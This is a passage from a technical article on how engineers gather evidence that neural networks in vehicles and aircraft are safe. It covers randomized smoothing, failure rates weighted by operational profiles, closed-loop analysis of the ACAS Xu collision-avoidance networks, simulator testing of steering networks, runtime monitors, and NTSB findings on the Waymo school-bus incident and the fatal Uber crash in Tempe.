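| 3.0 | 12% | 22% | 29% |

The 2025 system has a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. Together they are more than four times the size of VGG16, the largest network in the competition results described earlier. The theorem holds for any base classifier architecture, so it covers the combination.

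However, the 2025 figures come from only 100 pictures. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 74 per cent runs from about 65 to 82 per cent, so the six-point lead over the 2022 method could be due to chance. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, unlike a sound proof.

The certified changes are small. Within a distance of 1.0, an attacker can change one value by the full brightness scale of 255 steps, 1,000 values by 8 steps each, or all 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by less than one step each. The distance would have to be about 1.5 to cover a one-step change to every value. The proofs for vision transformers covered this change, though in much smaller pictures.

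Smoothing can also lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. In the 2019 experiments the smoothed classifier recognised 67 per cent of them with σ = 0.25 but only 44 per cent with σ = 1. Like a proof of local robustness, a certificate shows that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

### The cost of the votes

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Predicting a class without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, using 100 noisy copies of the picture. A car that records 30 pictures a second has about 0.033 seconds to process each one.

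The smoothed classifier abstains more often when it uses fewer copies, because the vote may be too close to determine a winner. It abstained on 12 per cent of pictures with 100 copies, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain by altering a picture to bring the vote closer to a tie. The car's designers would have to decide what the car does when the classifier abstains, since braking every time would cause rear-end collisions.

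Faster computers and parallel processing reduce the delay, but the number of runs remains a problem. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the method usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of copies per input. According to *RRISE* (2026), this makes the method hard to use in systems that must respond quickly.

Recent proposals reduce the computation by weakening the claim or adding assumptions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces 2,000 runs to 51, of which 50 choose the class and one supplies the certificate. Its guarantee is "marginal", meaning it holds on average over inputs like those used to calibrate the method but may fail for a particular picture. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly tenfold faster certification by treating the network as roughly linear near each input.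 The original theorem does not need this approximation, so an assessor would want to know how accurate it is.

A carmaker could do the slow certification in advance on held-out pictures. It would then know roughly what share of similar pictures the detector classifies correctly and robustly, but it would have no certificate for a picture the camera takes while the car is moving.

### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

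A failure rate depends on both the network and the operational profile, which is the software engineering term for the probability of each kind of input in use. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error as the combined probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. For a system that answers separate requests, this is the probability of failure on demand, a measure used in IEC 61508.

Suppose a carmaker has measured its detector's miss rate in three conditions and wants to use the detector in both a car and a truck that delivers at night. The figures in the table are invented.

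| Condition | Miss rate | Share of pedestrians, car | Misses, car | Share of pedestrians, truck | Misses, truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45% | 30% | 0.15% |
| Dusk | 3% | 8% | 0.24% | 20% | 0.60% |
| Rain at night | 20% | 2% | 0.40% | 50% | 10.00% |
| Total | | | 1.09% | | 10.75% |

The network has the same weights in both vehicles but misses almost ten times as many pedestrians in the truck. In the car, only 2 per cent of pedestrians appear in rain at night, but they account for more than a third of the misses.

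The profile also helps the carmaker design the test. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians from the car's journeys would include only about 20 in rain at night, too few for a useful estimate. The carmaker can instead test on 1,000 pedestrians in each condition and weight the three results. The total still counts every miss equally, though a miss at high speed is more dangerous than one in a car park.

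Xingyu Zhao (one of Bensalem's co-authors), Yi Dong and colleagues have built a reliability model on the operational profile. They divide the possible inputs into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same right answer. For each cell, they estimate how likely an input in use is to fall there and what fraction of the cell the network gets wrong. They multiply these two numbers, then add up the results for all the cells to estimate the network's failure rate. If 1 per cent of inputs fall in a cell and the network misclassifies 2 per cent of it, the cell adds 0.02 percentage points to the failure rate.

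The model connects robustness to reliability. A fragile region matters more the more often the car meets inputs from it, and a local robustness figure alone doesn't account for that frequency. But the estimate depends on knowing the profile. Pictures have far too many possible cells to examine one by one, so engineers need a compressed description of the inputs, which may leave out a detail that affects the detector.

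### When the road differs from the sample

Every method that estimates a failure rate from a sample assumes that the sample resembles the inputs the network will later receive. Houben and colleagues report that this assumption often fails and that the network's performance then usually gets worse. Weather and camera positions change, and some kinds of object become more or less common. A carnival or a cycle race can fill the street with people who look unlike anyone in the training data.

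The denoisers used in smoothing always leave a picture slightly different from the original, and even this modest change can affect a classifier's accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 results that Hedayatnia and colleagues compare, a classifier trained only on original pictures scored 62 per cent on denoised ones at the noise level used for larger distances. After further training on denoised pictures, it scored 73 per cent, and certified accuracy at a distance of 1.0 rose from 23 to 43 per cent. A held-out test on original pictures would not have revealed the problem. Underspecification adds to the difficulty, because two detectors with equal scores on the usual pictures can react differently to the same change.

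If the carmaker's cars start to drive more at night, it can update the shares in the table and recalculate, as long as the miss rate within each condition stays the same. If it moves the camera higher, the old miss rates may no longer apply, and it has to collect new pictures. It may not notice a new kind of input unless the car can detect unfamiliar pictures while driving.

A proof about the network remains valid when the car drives on different roads, though fewer of the car's inputs may fall in the region the proof covers. A smoothing certificate for a particular picture also remains valid, because the only randomness it relies on is noise that the engineers generate themselves. But their estimate of the share of future pictures that will get a certificate may no longer hold, because it is based on a sample of pictures from the original roads.

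Bensalem and colleagues argue that statistical guarantees are the realistic aim for large networks. Existing proof methods can handle only limited numbers of neurons or changing inputs, and testers find failures in trained networks too easily to expect a perfect one. A failure rate is a weaker claim than a proof but can cover much more of the detector's job. To defend that rate, the carmaker needs records of where, when and how it collected the pictures, because the network's weights can't reliably show whether the pictures match the roads where the car will drive.

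## Analysis and simulation of the whole system

A test or proof is open loop if it judges a network's outputs one at a time, and closed loop if each output changes the situation that produces the next input. For example, a car that brakes records different pictures from one that keeps going, while a stored test picture stays the same whatever the detector reports. Apart from miles driven on real roads, the evidence described so far is open loop. Engineers can also get closed-loop evidence before a vehicle enters service, by calculating how it will move or by simulating it.

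### What the ACAS Xu networks do

ACAS Xu helps the unmanned aircraft that carries it (the ownship) avoid another aircraft (the intruder). It gives the ownship one of five advisories every second. Four are turns, left or right, at 1.5 degrees a second (weak) or 3 degrees a second (strong). The fifth, "clear of conflict", means no turn is necessary.

The original design looks up each advisory in a table. Its makers calculated the table in advance by scoring every advisory in every situation, with penalties for near collisions and unnecessary alerts. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the table needs over 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to approximate an early version of the table in about 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of the five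 possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft.

Katz and colleagues checked open-loop properties of these networks. One requires a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left, and another requires some turn when the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". If the networks advised a strong left turn one second and a strong right turn the next, every output would satisfy the property about an intruder ahead, but the ownship would wobble by three degrees and keep flying towards the intruder.

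As evidence, agreement with the table has the same weakness. Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine networks for a related system that advises climbs and descents, and the networks gave the table's advisory 94.9 per cent of the time. That figure doesn't show whether the disagreements occur in harmless situations or in the last seconds before a collision.

### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the 45 networks prevent collisions at every permitted speed and from every direction. The ownship may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200. A near collision occurs when the aircraft are less than 500 feet (152 metres) apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

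The analysis rests on assumptions that favour the system:

- The sensors measure everything exactly.
- The ownship obeys each advisory at once, turns at exactly the advised rate, and flies straight when the advisory is "clear of conflict".
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line.

Real pilots and sensors do not always meet these conditions, but a collision avoidance system should at least work when they do. Bak and Tran also simplified the check itself by looking for near collisions only once a second.

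To make the problem finite, they put a rounding step, which they call quantisation, in front of the networks. The coarsest version rounds positions to a grid of 500 feet, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. The weights stay the same. Because the rounded inputs can take only a limited number of values, a program can run the networks on each of them instead of calculating bounds.

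The search is easier to follow with a simpler machine, a robot that drives towards a wall. Each second, its network outputs either "go", which moves the robot 4 metres, or "stop". The network's input is the gap to the wall, rounded down to whole metres, and a gap of less than 1 metre counts as a collision. The robot can collide only by a "go" from less than 5 metres away, so we run the network on 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. If it outputs "stop" every time, the robot can't hit the wall. If it outputs "go" at 4, the robot can hit the wall from a gap of 4 to 5 metres, and we have to look one second further back, at gaps of 8 to 9 metres. We continue until no earlier position could have led to the current one, or until we reach a position where the robot could have started.

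This is backward reachability. For the aircraft it works as follows:

1. The program covers all possible near collisions with small regions. Since only the relative positions matter, it always places the intruder at the same point, flying east. The coarsest grid gives 1,267,200 regions, each of which includes a particular last advisory.
2. For each region, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. The last advisory fixes the ownship's turn rate, so the motion during that second is linear and the calculation is exact.
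3. It lists the grid cells that these earlier positions touch and runs the networks on each cell, once for every advisory that could have come before.
4. It keeps the cells where the networks would have given the advisory that led to the near collision and discards the others.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with what is left. If nothing is left, no path leads to that region. If the remaining positions include one more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) away, where the system is not yet active, the program has found a path from an ordinary start to a near collision.

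A path found in this way belongs to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran run the original networks from the same starting point. If the aircraft stay apart in that run, Bak and Tran halve one of the grid sizes and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a near collision with the original networks.

### The collisions it found

The attempted proof failed within a minute. In one of the first near collisions, the intruder comes up from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flies at 114. The ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the published starting positions imply that the aircraft would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if both flew straight. After seven seconds of "clear of conflict", with the intruder still 54,500 feet away, the networks advise a weak right turn. They keep advising right turns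 for the next 54 seconds. The ownship turns through almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft come within 254 feet of each other. Checking any single advisory would probably not reveal the problem, because one second of a weak right turn does no harm.

Bak and Tran describe three more cases in detail.

| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | What happened |
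|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft still came within 309 feet |
| 964 | 1,198 | The networks kept advising right turns, and the aircraft were 498 feet apart when they reached the same height |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right late in the encounter |

For the first case in the table, Bak and Tran suggest making the system active at a longer range, which would probably mean retraining the networks. It would also change the requirement, so the analysis has found a possible validation problem. But the ownship flies almost 8,000 feet in the 56 seconds after the first advisory, so a different turn might also have taken it far enough away.

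The last case probably comes from how the system represents direction. The networks receive the direction to the intruder as a number between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship, this number jumps between −180 and 180, although the aircraft have hardly moved. The advisory switched at exactly that moment. A local robustness proof for an input of −179 degrees would not cover 179 degrees, because the numbers are far apart even though the directions differ by only 2 degrees.

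### The proof with stricter speed limits

Since the ownship was slow in many of the near collisions, Bak and Tran tried again with ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and a finer grid. This time the proof succeeded, covering 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. When they lowered the range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, near collisions reappeared, including the one at 964 feet per second in the table.

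The safe range corresponds to about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour, faster than an airliner cruises. Few operators of unmanned aircraft could use a guarantee that holds only at such speeds. The guarantee also applies only to the version with rounding, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding step into the aircraft. Bak and Tran consider this requirement acceptable because rounding usually makes a controller only slightly worse and their method works for a network of any size or type. However, the method needs a small number of inputs, so it would not work on camera images.

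Checking only once a second is another limitation, because two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second each can enter and leave the 500-foot zone between checks. However, the proof covers every starting position, including those a fraction of a second further along the same path, so it would miss a near collision only if this small shift in starting position changed the advisories. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

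### Random simulation of the same encounters

Bak and Tran compared their search with ordinary simulation. They simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. When the aircraft flew at the same height, each batch contained 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the vertical separation was shrinking, all 100 batches together contained only about seven. More than nine in ten batches therefore contained none, and an engineer who ran a single batch would probably have concluded that the system was safe.

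Simulation also missed the more extreme cases. The ownship never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a simulated near collision, compared with 964 in the case that the backward search found. (One sentence in the paper describes the simulated failures as having slow intruders and fast ownships, but its figures show the reverse.)

These simulations drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole permitted range, so they don't show how often the networks would fail in real traffic. An earlier study of the networks used realistic encounters and sensor noise, and put the probability of a near collision at about one in 10,000. Assessors usually judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well by that measure even if it causes some collisions, as in the case of the intruder from behind, so a regulator would also want to know about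 those cases.

All of these results concern neural networks built for research to compress the table from an early prototype of ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran did not analyse that table or the current ACAS Xu, so their results don't show that either has the same faults.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Other teams have relaxed some of these assumptions but tightened others. Julian and Kochenderfer work forwards from the start of an encounter. They use a network verifier to find which advisories are possible in each small region, then calculate every position the aircraft could reach. After a strong advisory, their ownship may turn at any rate from 2 to 4 degrees a second, and the intruder may turn too. The method can also include sensor errors and pilot delays. They report proofs of safety for networks that advise turns and for others that advise climbs and descents. When they allowed the aircraft still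 more freedom, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

Julian and Kochenderfer used their own simplified networks, inspired by ACAS Xu. For the version that advises turns, they fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. According to Bak and Tran, that analysis took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method analysed the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds in about a minute, though it assumed perfect sensors and exact turns. Forward analysis is also incomplete, because its ranges are wider than the true ones, so a collision it finds may not be real.

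Clavière and colleagues designed a forward analysis that covers every instant instead of one per second. It handles all 45 networks in principle, but in their example the aircraft fly at the same height with speeds fixed at 700 and 600 feet per second. The sensors detect the intruder only at 8,000 feet, and the encounter lasts at most 20 seconds. An engineer can't combine these results into a proof that covers all speeds, every instant and imperfect sensors, because each result applies to a different set of encounters or networks.

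### Steering networks in recorded and simulated drives

The motion of two aircraft at constant speed is unusually easy to describe with formulas. For a car that steers by camera, engineers usually close the loop with a simulator. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared this closed-loop testing with open-loop testing for three steering networks. The networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, were built for a public competition run by the online-course company Udacity.

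In an offline test, the network receives images from a recorded drive, and the testers average the difference between its steering angles and the correct ones. In an online test, the network steers a simulated car, and the testers measure how far the car strays from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues set the limits at an average error of 2.5 degrees offline and a deviation of about one metre online. They chose 2.5 degrees because a car pointing that far off course at 30 kilometres per hour drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds. They created 90 scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic, and ran both tests on each.

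| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Offline and online tests disagreed in 46 to 63 per cent of scenarios, depending on the network. In 150 cases the network passed offline and failed online, while the reverse happened twice. In those two cases the results were close to the limits, and the road was too short for the car to drift any further.

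In one scenario the steering error was always below 1 degree, but the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. A car that points 1 degree away from the direction of the road moves 1.75 metres sideways in 100 metres. A good driver would notice and steer back. An offline test can't show whether the network would, because its pictures come from a car that stayed on course. In an online test, every small error changes the next picture, and the errors can accumulate.

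The disagreement between offline and online tests is large partly because these networks drove so badly. They failed 72 to 76 of the 90 online tests, which included snow, rain and fog, whereas Udacity's real test images show only sunshine. Better networks would probably pass both kinds of test more often. The direction of the disagreement matters more to a carmaker. Each network failed online in 75 to 80 per cent of the scenarios it had passed offline, so an offline pass was poor evidence of safe driving.

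Simulation is slow, so Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the faster offline test would be enough. They used a program to search the results for rules that linked features of a scenario to agreement between the offline test and the simulation. They then ran more scenarios to measure how reliable each rule was. The study used over 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

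The best rule for predicting agreement, which applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings, had a probability of 71 per cent. A tester who relied on it to skip the simulation would be misled in more than a quarter of cases. A rule for Autumn predicted disagreement on curved roads with 95 per cent accuracy. That rule doesn't save any simulation, but it shows where simulation is most needed. The rules differed from network to network, so a carmaker would have to repeat the analysis for its own network.

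### Simulated cars and a physical one

The value of an online test in a simulator depends on how realistic the simulator is. Ul Haq and colleagues compared the networks' errors on simulated pictures and similar real ones. The average errors differed by no more than 2.5 degrees in about 96 per cent of comparisons for Autumn and Komanda, but in only 66 per cent for Chauffeur, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to the texture of real photographs. Comparing errors on pictures doesn't show whether a real car would follow the same path as a simulated one.

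In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a one-sixteenth-scale model car around an 11-metre indoor track at up to 1.4 metres a second, and built a copy of the car and track in a simulator. They trained three lane-keeping networks for each environment. In normal conditions, all six completed 50 laps without leaving the track.

The steering angles in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, but the paths differed. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest that this was because real pictures contain more noise and real motors take time to respond. If they had compared only the networks' outputs, they would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

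They then drove 642 single laps with altered pictures. In most of these they added noise, blur, fog or another degradation. The simulated car left the track and failed to return in 152 of 285 laps, and the physical car in 191 of 285. The outcomes of matching laps were equally severe in 58 per cent of cases. The physical car did worse in 27 per cent and the simulated car in 15 per cent.

In the other laps, Stocco and colleagues added a pattern designed to make the network steer the wrong way. The simulated car then did worse than the physical one. Chauffeur drove off the simulated track in 8 of 12 laps but completed all 12 on the physical track. They think the natural variation in real pictures makes such patterns less effective. A simulator can therefore make a car look safer or less safe than it is, depending on the kind of disturbance.

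Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulator and the physical car, using the same architecture but different images. In all these comparisons, some of the differences may therefore come from the weights rather than the environment. The study also used a small car on an empty track at walking pace, so the percentages probably don't apply to road vehicles in traffic, even if the same kinds of mismatch occur there.

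Simulation can still help testers decide what to try on a real vehicle. Of 86 altered laps that the simulated car completed successfully, 25 failed on the physical track. The researchers ranked the 86 by how uncertain the network had been in the simulator. Running only the more uncertain half on the physical track would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures. The four missed failures were all severe, so the ranking is better for ordering tests than for deciding which to leave out.

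### Network errors that hardly affect the vehicle

The steering studies mostly show small errors with large effects. Large errors can also have small effects, for example when a tracker compensates for objects the detector misses. If a researcher puts a sticker on a stop sign and a detector then misses the sign in most pictures, the test shows a fault in the detector but doesn't show whether the car would drive past the sign.

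Suppose, with invented figures, that the sticker makes the detector miss the sign in nine pictures out of ten. The car takes 60 pictures as it approaches the sign from 60 to 30 metres away. The tracker accepts a sign after two detections and remembers it. If the misses were independent, the chance of fewer than two detections, and so of the car missing the sign, would be 0.9^60 + 60 × 0.1 × 0.9^59, or about 1.4 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the detector on a single picture.

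The misses would not be independent, since successive pictures of the same sticker are very similar. If the detector missed the sign from every angle at that distance, the tracker would have no earlier detection to carry forward. The true figure could then be anywhere up to 90 per cent, and testers could find it only by running the detector, tracker and planner together while the car approaches the sign.

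A team that decides which faults to fix by the detector's error rate may spend months on one that the tracker already compensates for. Network-level results can overstate or understate a fault's effect on the whole system. Stocco and colleagues cite an earlier study by Codevilla and others, which found that two networks with similar prediction errors could differ greatly in how well they drove.

### Including the vehicle's motion in the network

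Researchers who work on network verifiers can reasonably reply that a verifier can analyse any calculation written as a network, including one that models the vehicle's motion. The property then concerns the system instead of a single output. Several benchmarks in the 2026 competition begin to do this.

One of them, from the α,β-CROWN team, concerns a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that moves in two dimensions. Six numbers describe its state. The aim is to prove Lyapunov stability, which here means that the controller brings the drone back to its target from anywhere in a stated region. The usual way is to find a function V that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls with every step, like the energy of a pendulum as it swings to a stop.

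In a simpler example, a cart on a rail is x metres from its target, and each second its controller moves it halfway there. Let V be the distance to the target, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). We join the controller, the cart's motion and V into one network that outputs the change in V over one second, which is −V/2. When the cart is between 0.1 and 4 metres from the target on either side, the output is at most −0.05. A cart that starts within 4 metres therefore gets at least 0.05 metres closer each second until it is within 0.1 metres of the target.

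The verifier checks only one second of motion, but the conclusion holds for as long as the cart runs. This avoids the undecidable problem of verifying a network that receives its own output indefinitely. For the drone, Ladner and colleagues list 80 verification problems, each covering a ring-shaped set of states in which V lies between two values. The controller and V are both trained networks.

A second benchmark, cersyve, contains 12 problems about neural certificates for control systems. A neural certificate is a trained network that plays a role similar to V's. The systems have two to six inputs, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

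The third example concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. No formula turns the aircraft's position into a picture, so the researchers joined the steering network to an image generator. Two of the combined network's four inputs describe the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. With these four inputs in place of a camera picture, a verifier can handle the problem. The property requires the steering command to stay within a margin of a simple linear formula. This is not yet a safety property, but an engineer could use the formula, with the margin as its uncertainty, in a separate calculation of how the aircraft moves.

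These benchmarks show that a network verifier can prove facts about a system if it is given a suitable model of the system, but the proofs depend on that model. The quadrotor benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that the verifier does not have to handle trigonometric functions. If the real drone moves slightly differently, V might rise where the model predicts a fall. Engineers can allow for this by requiring V to fall by more than the largest possible modelling error, but they then have to establish that error for every state in the region.

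A new version of the competition's format for writing properties also makes closed-loop questions easier to state, because one property can now refer to several networks or to repeated uses of the same one. An analyst could use it to ask where a vehicle will be after ten steps. However, each step adds another copy of the controller, which gives branch and bound more neurons to split.

### Sensors, simulators and people

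The six numbers that describe the drone and the five inputs to each ACAS Xu network are measurements from other devices. In ACAS Xu, these are a transponder, radar, infrared sensors and cameras. An analyst can replace each exact value with a range if the maker of the sensor can state its largest error, which is realistic for a radar distance. Nobody can give a similar limit for how much a camera picture of a pedestrian at dusk may differ from the training pictures. The image generator in the taxiing benchmark doesn't solve this, because the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and these may not include a wet taxiway.

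Simulators have a similar limit, because their pedestrians walk as programmed or as recorded. Stocco and colleagues mention a comparison by Borg and others in which two simulators showed low agreement on test results. A carmaker could run important scenarios in more than one simulator and investigate the differences. Simulators that agree may still share a mistake, such as a road surface that is always dry, so the carmaker also needs some track tests.

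People are the hardest part to model. ACAS Xu advises a remote pilot, who may react late or turn the wrong way. Analyses also differ in what they assume the pilot does after a "clear of conflict" advisory. Bak and Tran assume that the ownship flies straight, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer let it turn by up to 1.5 degrees a second in either direction. A proof that assumes straight flight doesn't cover a pilot who begins a gentle turn because the system has reported no danger. An analyst can include a delay or a range of turns, but the limits have to come from watching pilots at work, from trials or, if those missed something, from accident investigations.

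## Evidence from systems in operation

A car on the road will meet situations that its makers left out of their proofs, tests and simulations. Engineers can prepare for this with a runtime monitor, a program that checks the network while it runs and hands control to a fallback when an input looks unfamiliar or an output implausible. If something still goes wrong, accident investigators work backwards from the failure to find which parts of the system contributed.

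### What a monitor checks

A typical monitor calculates an anomaly score for each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It can base the score on the input, the output or the activity of the neurons in between.

Suppose the small network receives the faulty sensor reading (1.5, 0) again. An input monitor notices that 1.5 is out of range, and an output monitor notices that y is 3, above the proved limit. A monitor that uses neuron activations can apply the distance measure from surprise adequacy:

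1. Before the network enters service, engineers run the training data through it and store the pair (h1, h2) for each example.
2. In service, the monitor reads h1 and h2 for each new input and finds the closest stored pair.
3. If the distance to that pair is more than, say, 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm.

The faulty reading is far enough from every stored pair to set off the alarm. But if the sensor reports (0, 1.5) instead, the hidden neurons output (1.5, 0). The permitted input (0.75, 0.75) gives the same pair and the same y, so the activation and output monitors cannot detect the fault, and only the input monitor can.

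A range check is little use for camera pictures, because every pixel of an unusual picture still lies between 0 and 255. The monitor has to use either a model of ordinary pictures or the network's activations. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, mention a monitor that used activations from every layer. Landgren and Tranheden, who designed it, found that which layers held useful information depended on the network and the task, so each network may need its own monitor. Engineers who retrain a detector would also have to store its activations again.

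### Misses and false alarms

A monitor's miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an input reduces misses but causes more false alarms, so a supplier who quotes only one rate gives little information about the monitor's performance.

Henriksson and colleagues proposed a common set of measures and tried them on two monitors. One monitor used only the output of an image classifier that was 91.9 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10. The monitor's anomaly score was 1 minus the highest softmax probability, which assumes that a network will be unsure about unfamiliar pictures. The researchers mixed 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures with 10,000 from Tiny ImageNet, which counted as unfamiliar.

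The other monitor, a variational autoencoder, used only the input. This kind of network learns to compress and rebuild pictures and can then estimate how probable a new picture is. The monitor learned from simulated pictures of a sunny highway, and the unfamiliar pictures showed either city streets or the same highway in fog.

| Measure | Output monitor | Input monitor, fog | Input monitor, city |
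|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unfamiliar picture scores higher than an ordinary one | 85.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar pictures caught, with 5% false alarms | 28.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of alarms that are correct, when catching 95% of unfamiliar pictures | 62.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of all pictures accepted when every unfamiliar one is rejected | 0% | 50% | 62% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the output monitor missed almost three-quarters of the unfamiliar pictures, despite its respectable figure of 85.7 per cent. To catch 95 per cent of them, it would have to flag about 57 per cent of the ordinary pictures too. The classifier returned to its original accuracy only when the monitor rejected 77 per cent of the mixed set, including more than half of the ordinary pictures.

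This test was somewhat biased against the output monitor because Tiny ImageNet contains some of the same kinds of animal and vehicle as CIFAR-10, yet the study counted every answer on it as wrong. Still, the result agrees with a wider finding, reported by Houben and colleagues, that image classifiers often give confident answers on data unlike their training data.

The input monitor's perfect scores come from an easier test. In the last row, 50 and 62 per cent are the shares of ordinary pictures in the two mixtures, so the monitor separated the ordinary pictures from the others completely. All the pictures came from one simulator, and the researchers made the foggy ones by adding fog to the sunny ones. The monitor wasn't attached to a driving network, so the study doesn't show whether the monitor would flag the pictures that a detector gets wrong. It also doesn't show which of the two monitors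 is better, because they were tested on different pictures.

The autoencoder is itself a neural network, and Henriksson and colleagues ask whether using one network to supervise another improves safety. As with a pair of detectors, engineers would need evidence that the two networks don't fail on the same images.

Monitoring a detector is harder than monitoring a classifier. Houben and colleagues write that few researchers had studied detector monitoring by 2021. One design they describe uses a second network to check whether each detected object is normal, so it would not check a pedestrian the detector had missed.

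### What happens after the alarm

An alarm helps only if the system has something safer to do and enough time to do it. Henriksson and colleagues propose a "safe track", a simpler controller without machine learning that engineers can certify by conventional methods. They cite an early example from a newspaper printing press, where a neural network controlled the ink. When the measured result differed too much from the predicted one, a conventional controller took over and brought the press back to the desired range.

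A car has no equally harmless alternative, since needless braking is dangerous too. At 30 pictures a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would produce three false alarms every two seconds. Even a rate of one in a million pictures would produce a false alarm about every nine hours of driving. The designers could make the car wait for ten alarms in a row before braking, but at 15 metres a second it would travel five metres in that time. Similar pictures also tend to cause similar errors, so false alarms would often come in runs, and the delay would remove fewer of them than if the errors were independent.

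Some driverless cars ask a person for help. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a school bus that was picking up children. The car stopped and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

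In this case the car correctly stopped and queried a person. It was stationary and had time to wait until the bus retracted its stop arms. The fallback failed because the person gave the wrong answer, so a lower miss rate in the software would not have helped.

### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV with experimental driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). A safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, sat behind the wheel.

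The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the vehicle's data. Apart from the first radar detection, the classifications in the table came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
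| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

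The software detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Network-level testing could have exposed this weakness by running the classifier on recordings of people pushing bicycles at night and counting how often the label changed. A test generator that slightly altered such recordings might also have found it. A local robustness proof would probably have missed it, because such proofs cover only tiny changes to the input, and sensor data changes far more over five seconds of approach.

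The changing labels did so much damage because the tracking code discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed, and so lost the evidence that the object was moving across the road. When the class briefly stayed the same, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it. No proof or test of the classifier alone could have revealed either rule. Engineers could have found them by reviewing the tracking code, or by replaying a recorded crossing through the classifier and tracker together.

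The software also never assigned a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict that they would cross from a steady track of their movement. ATG's safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered it. ATG's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. This was a validation failure, because the requirement left out something the company already knew happened on its roads.

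#### One second without braking

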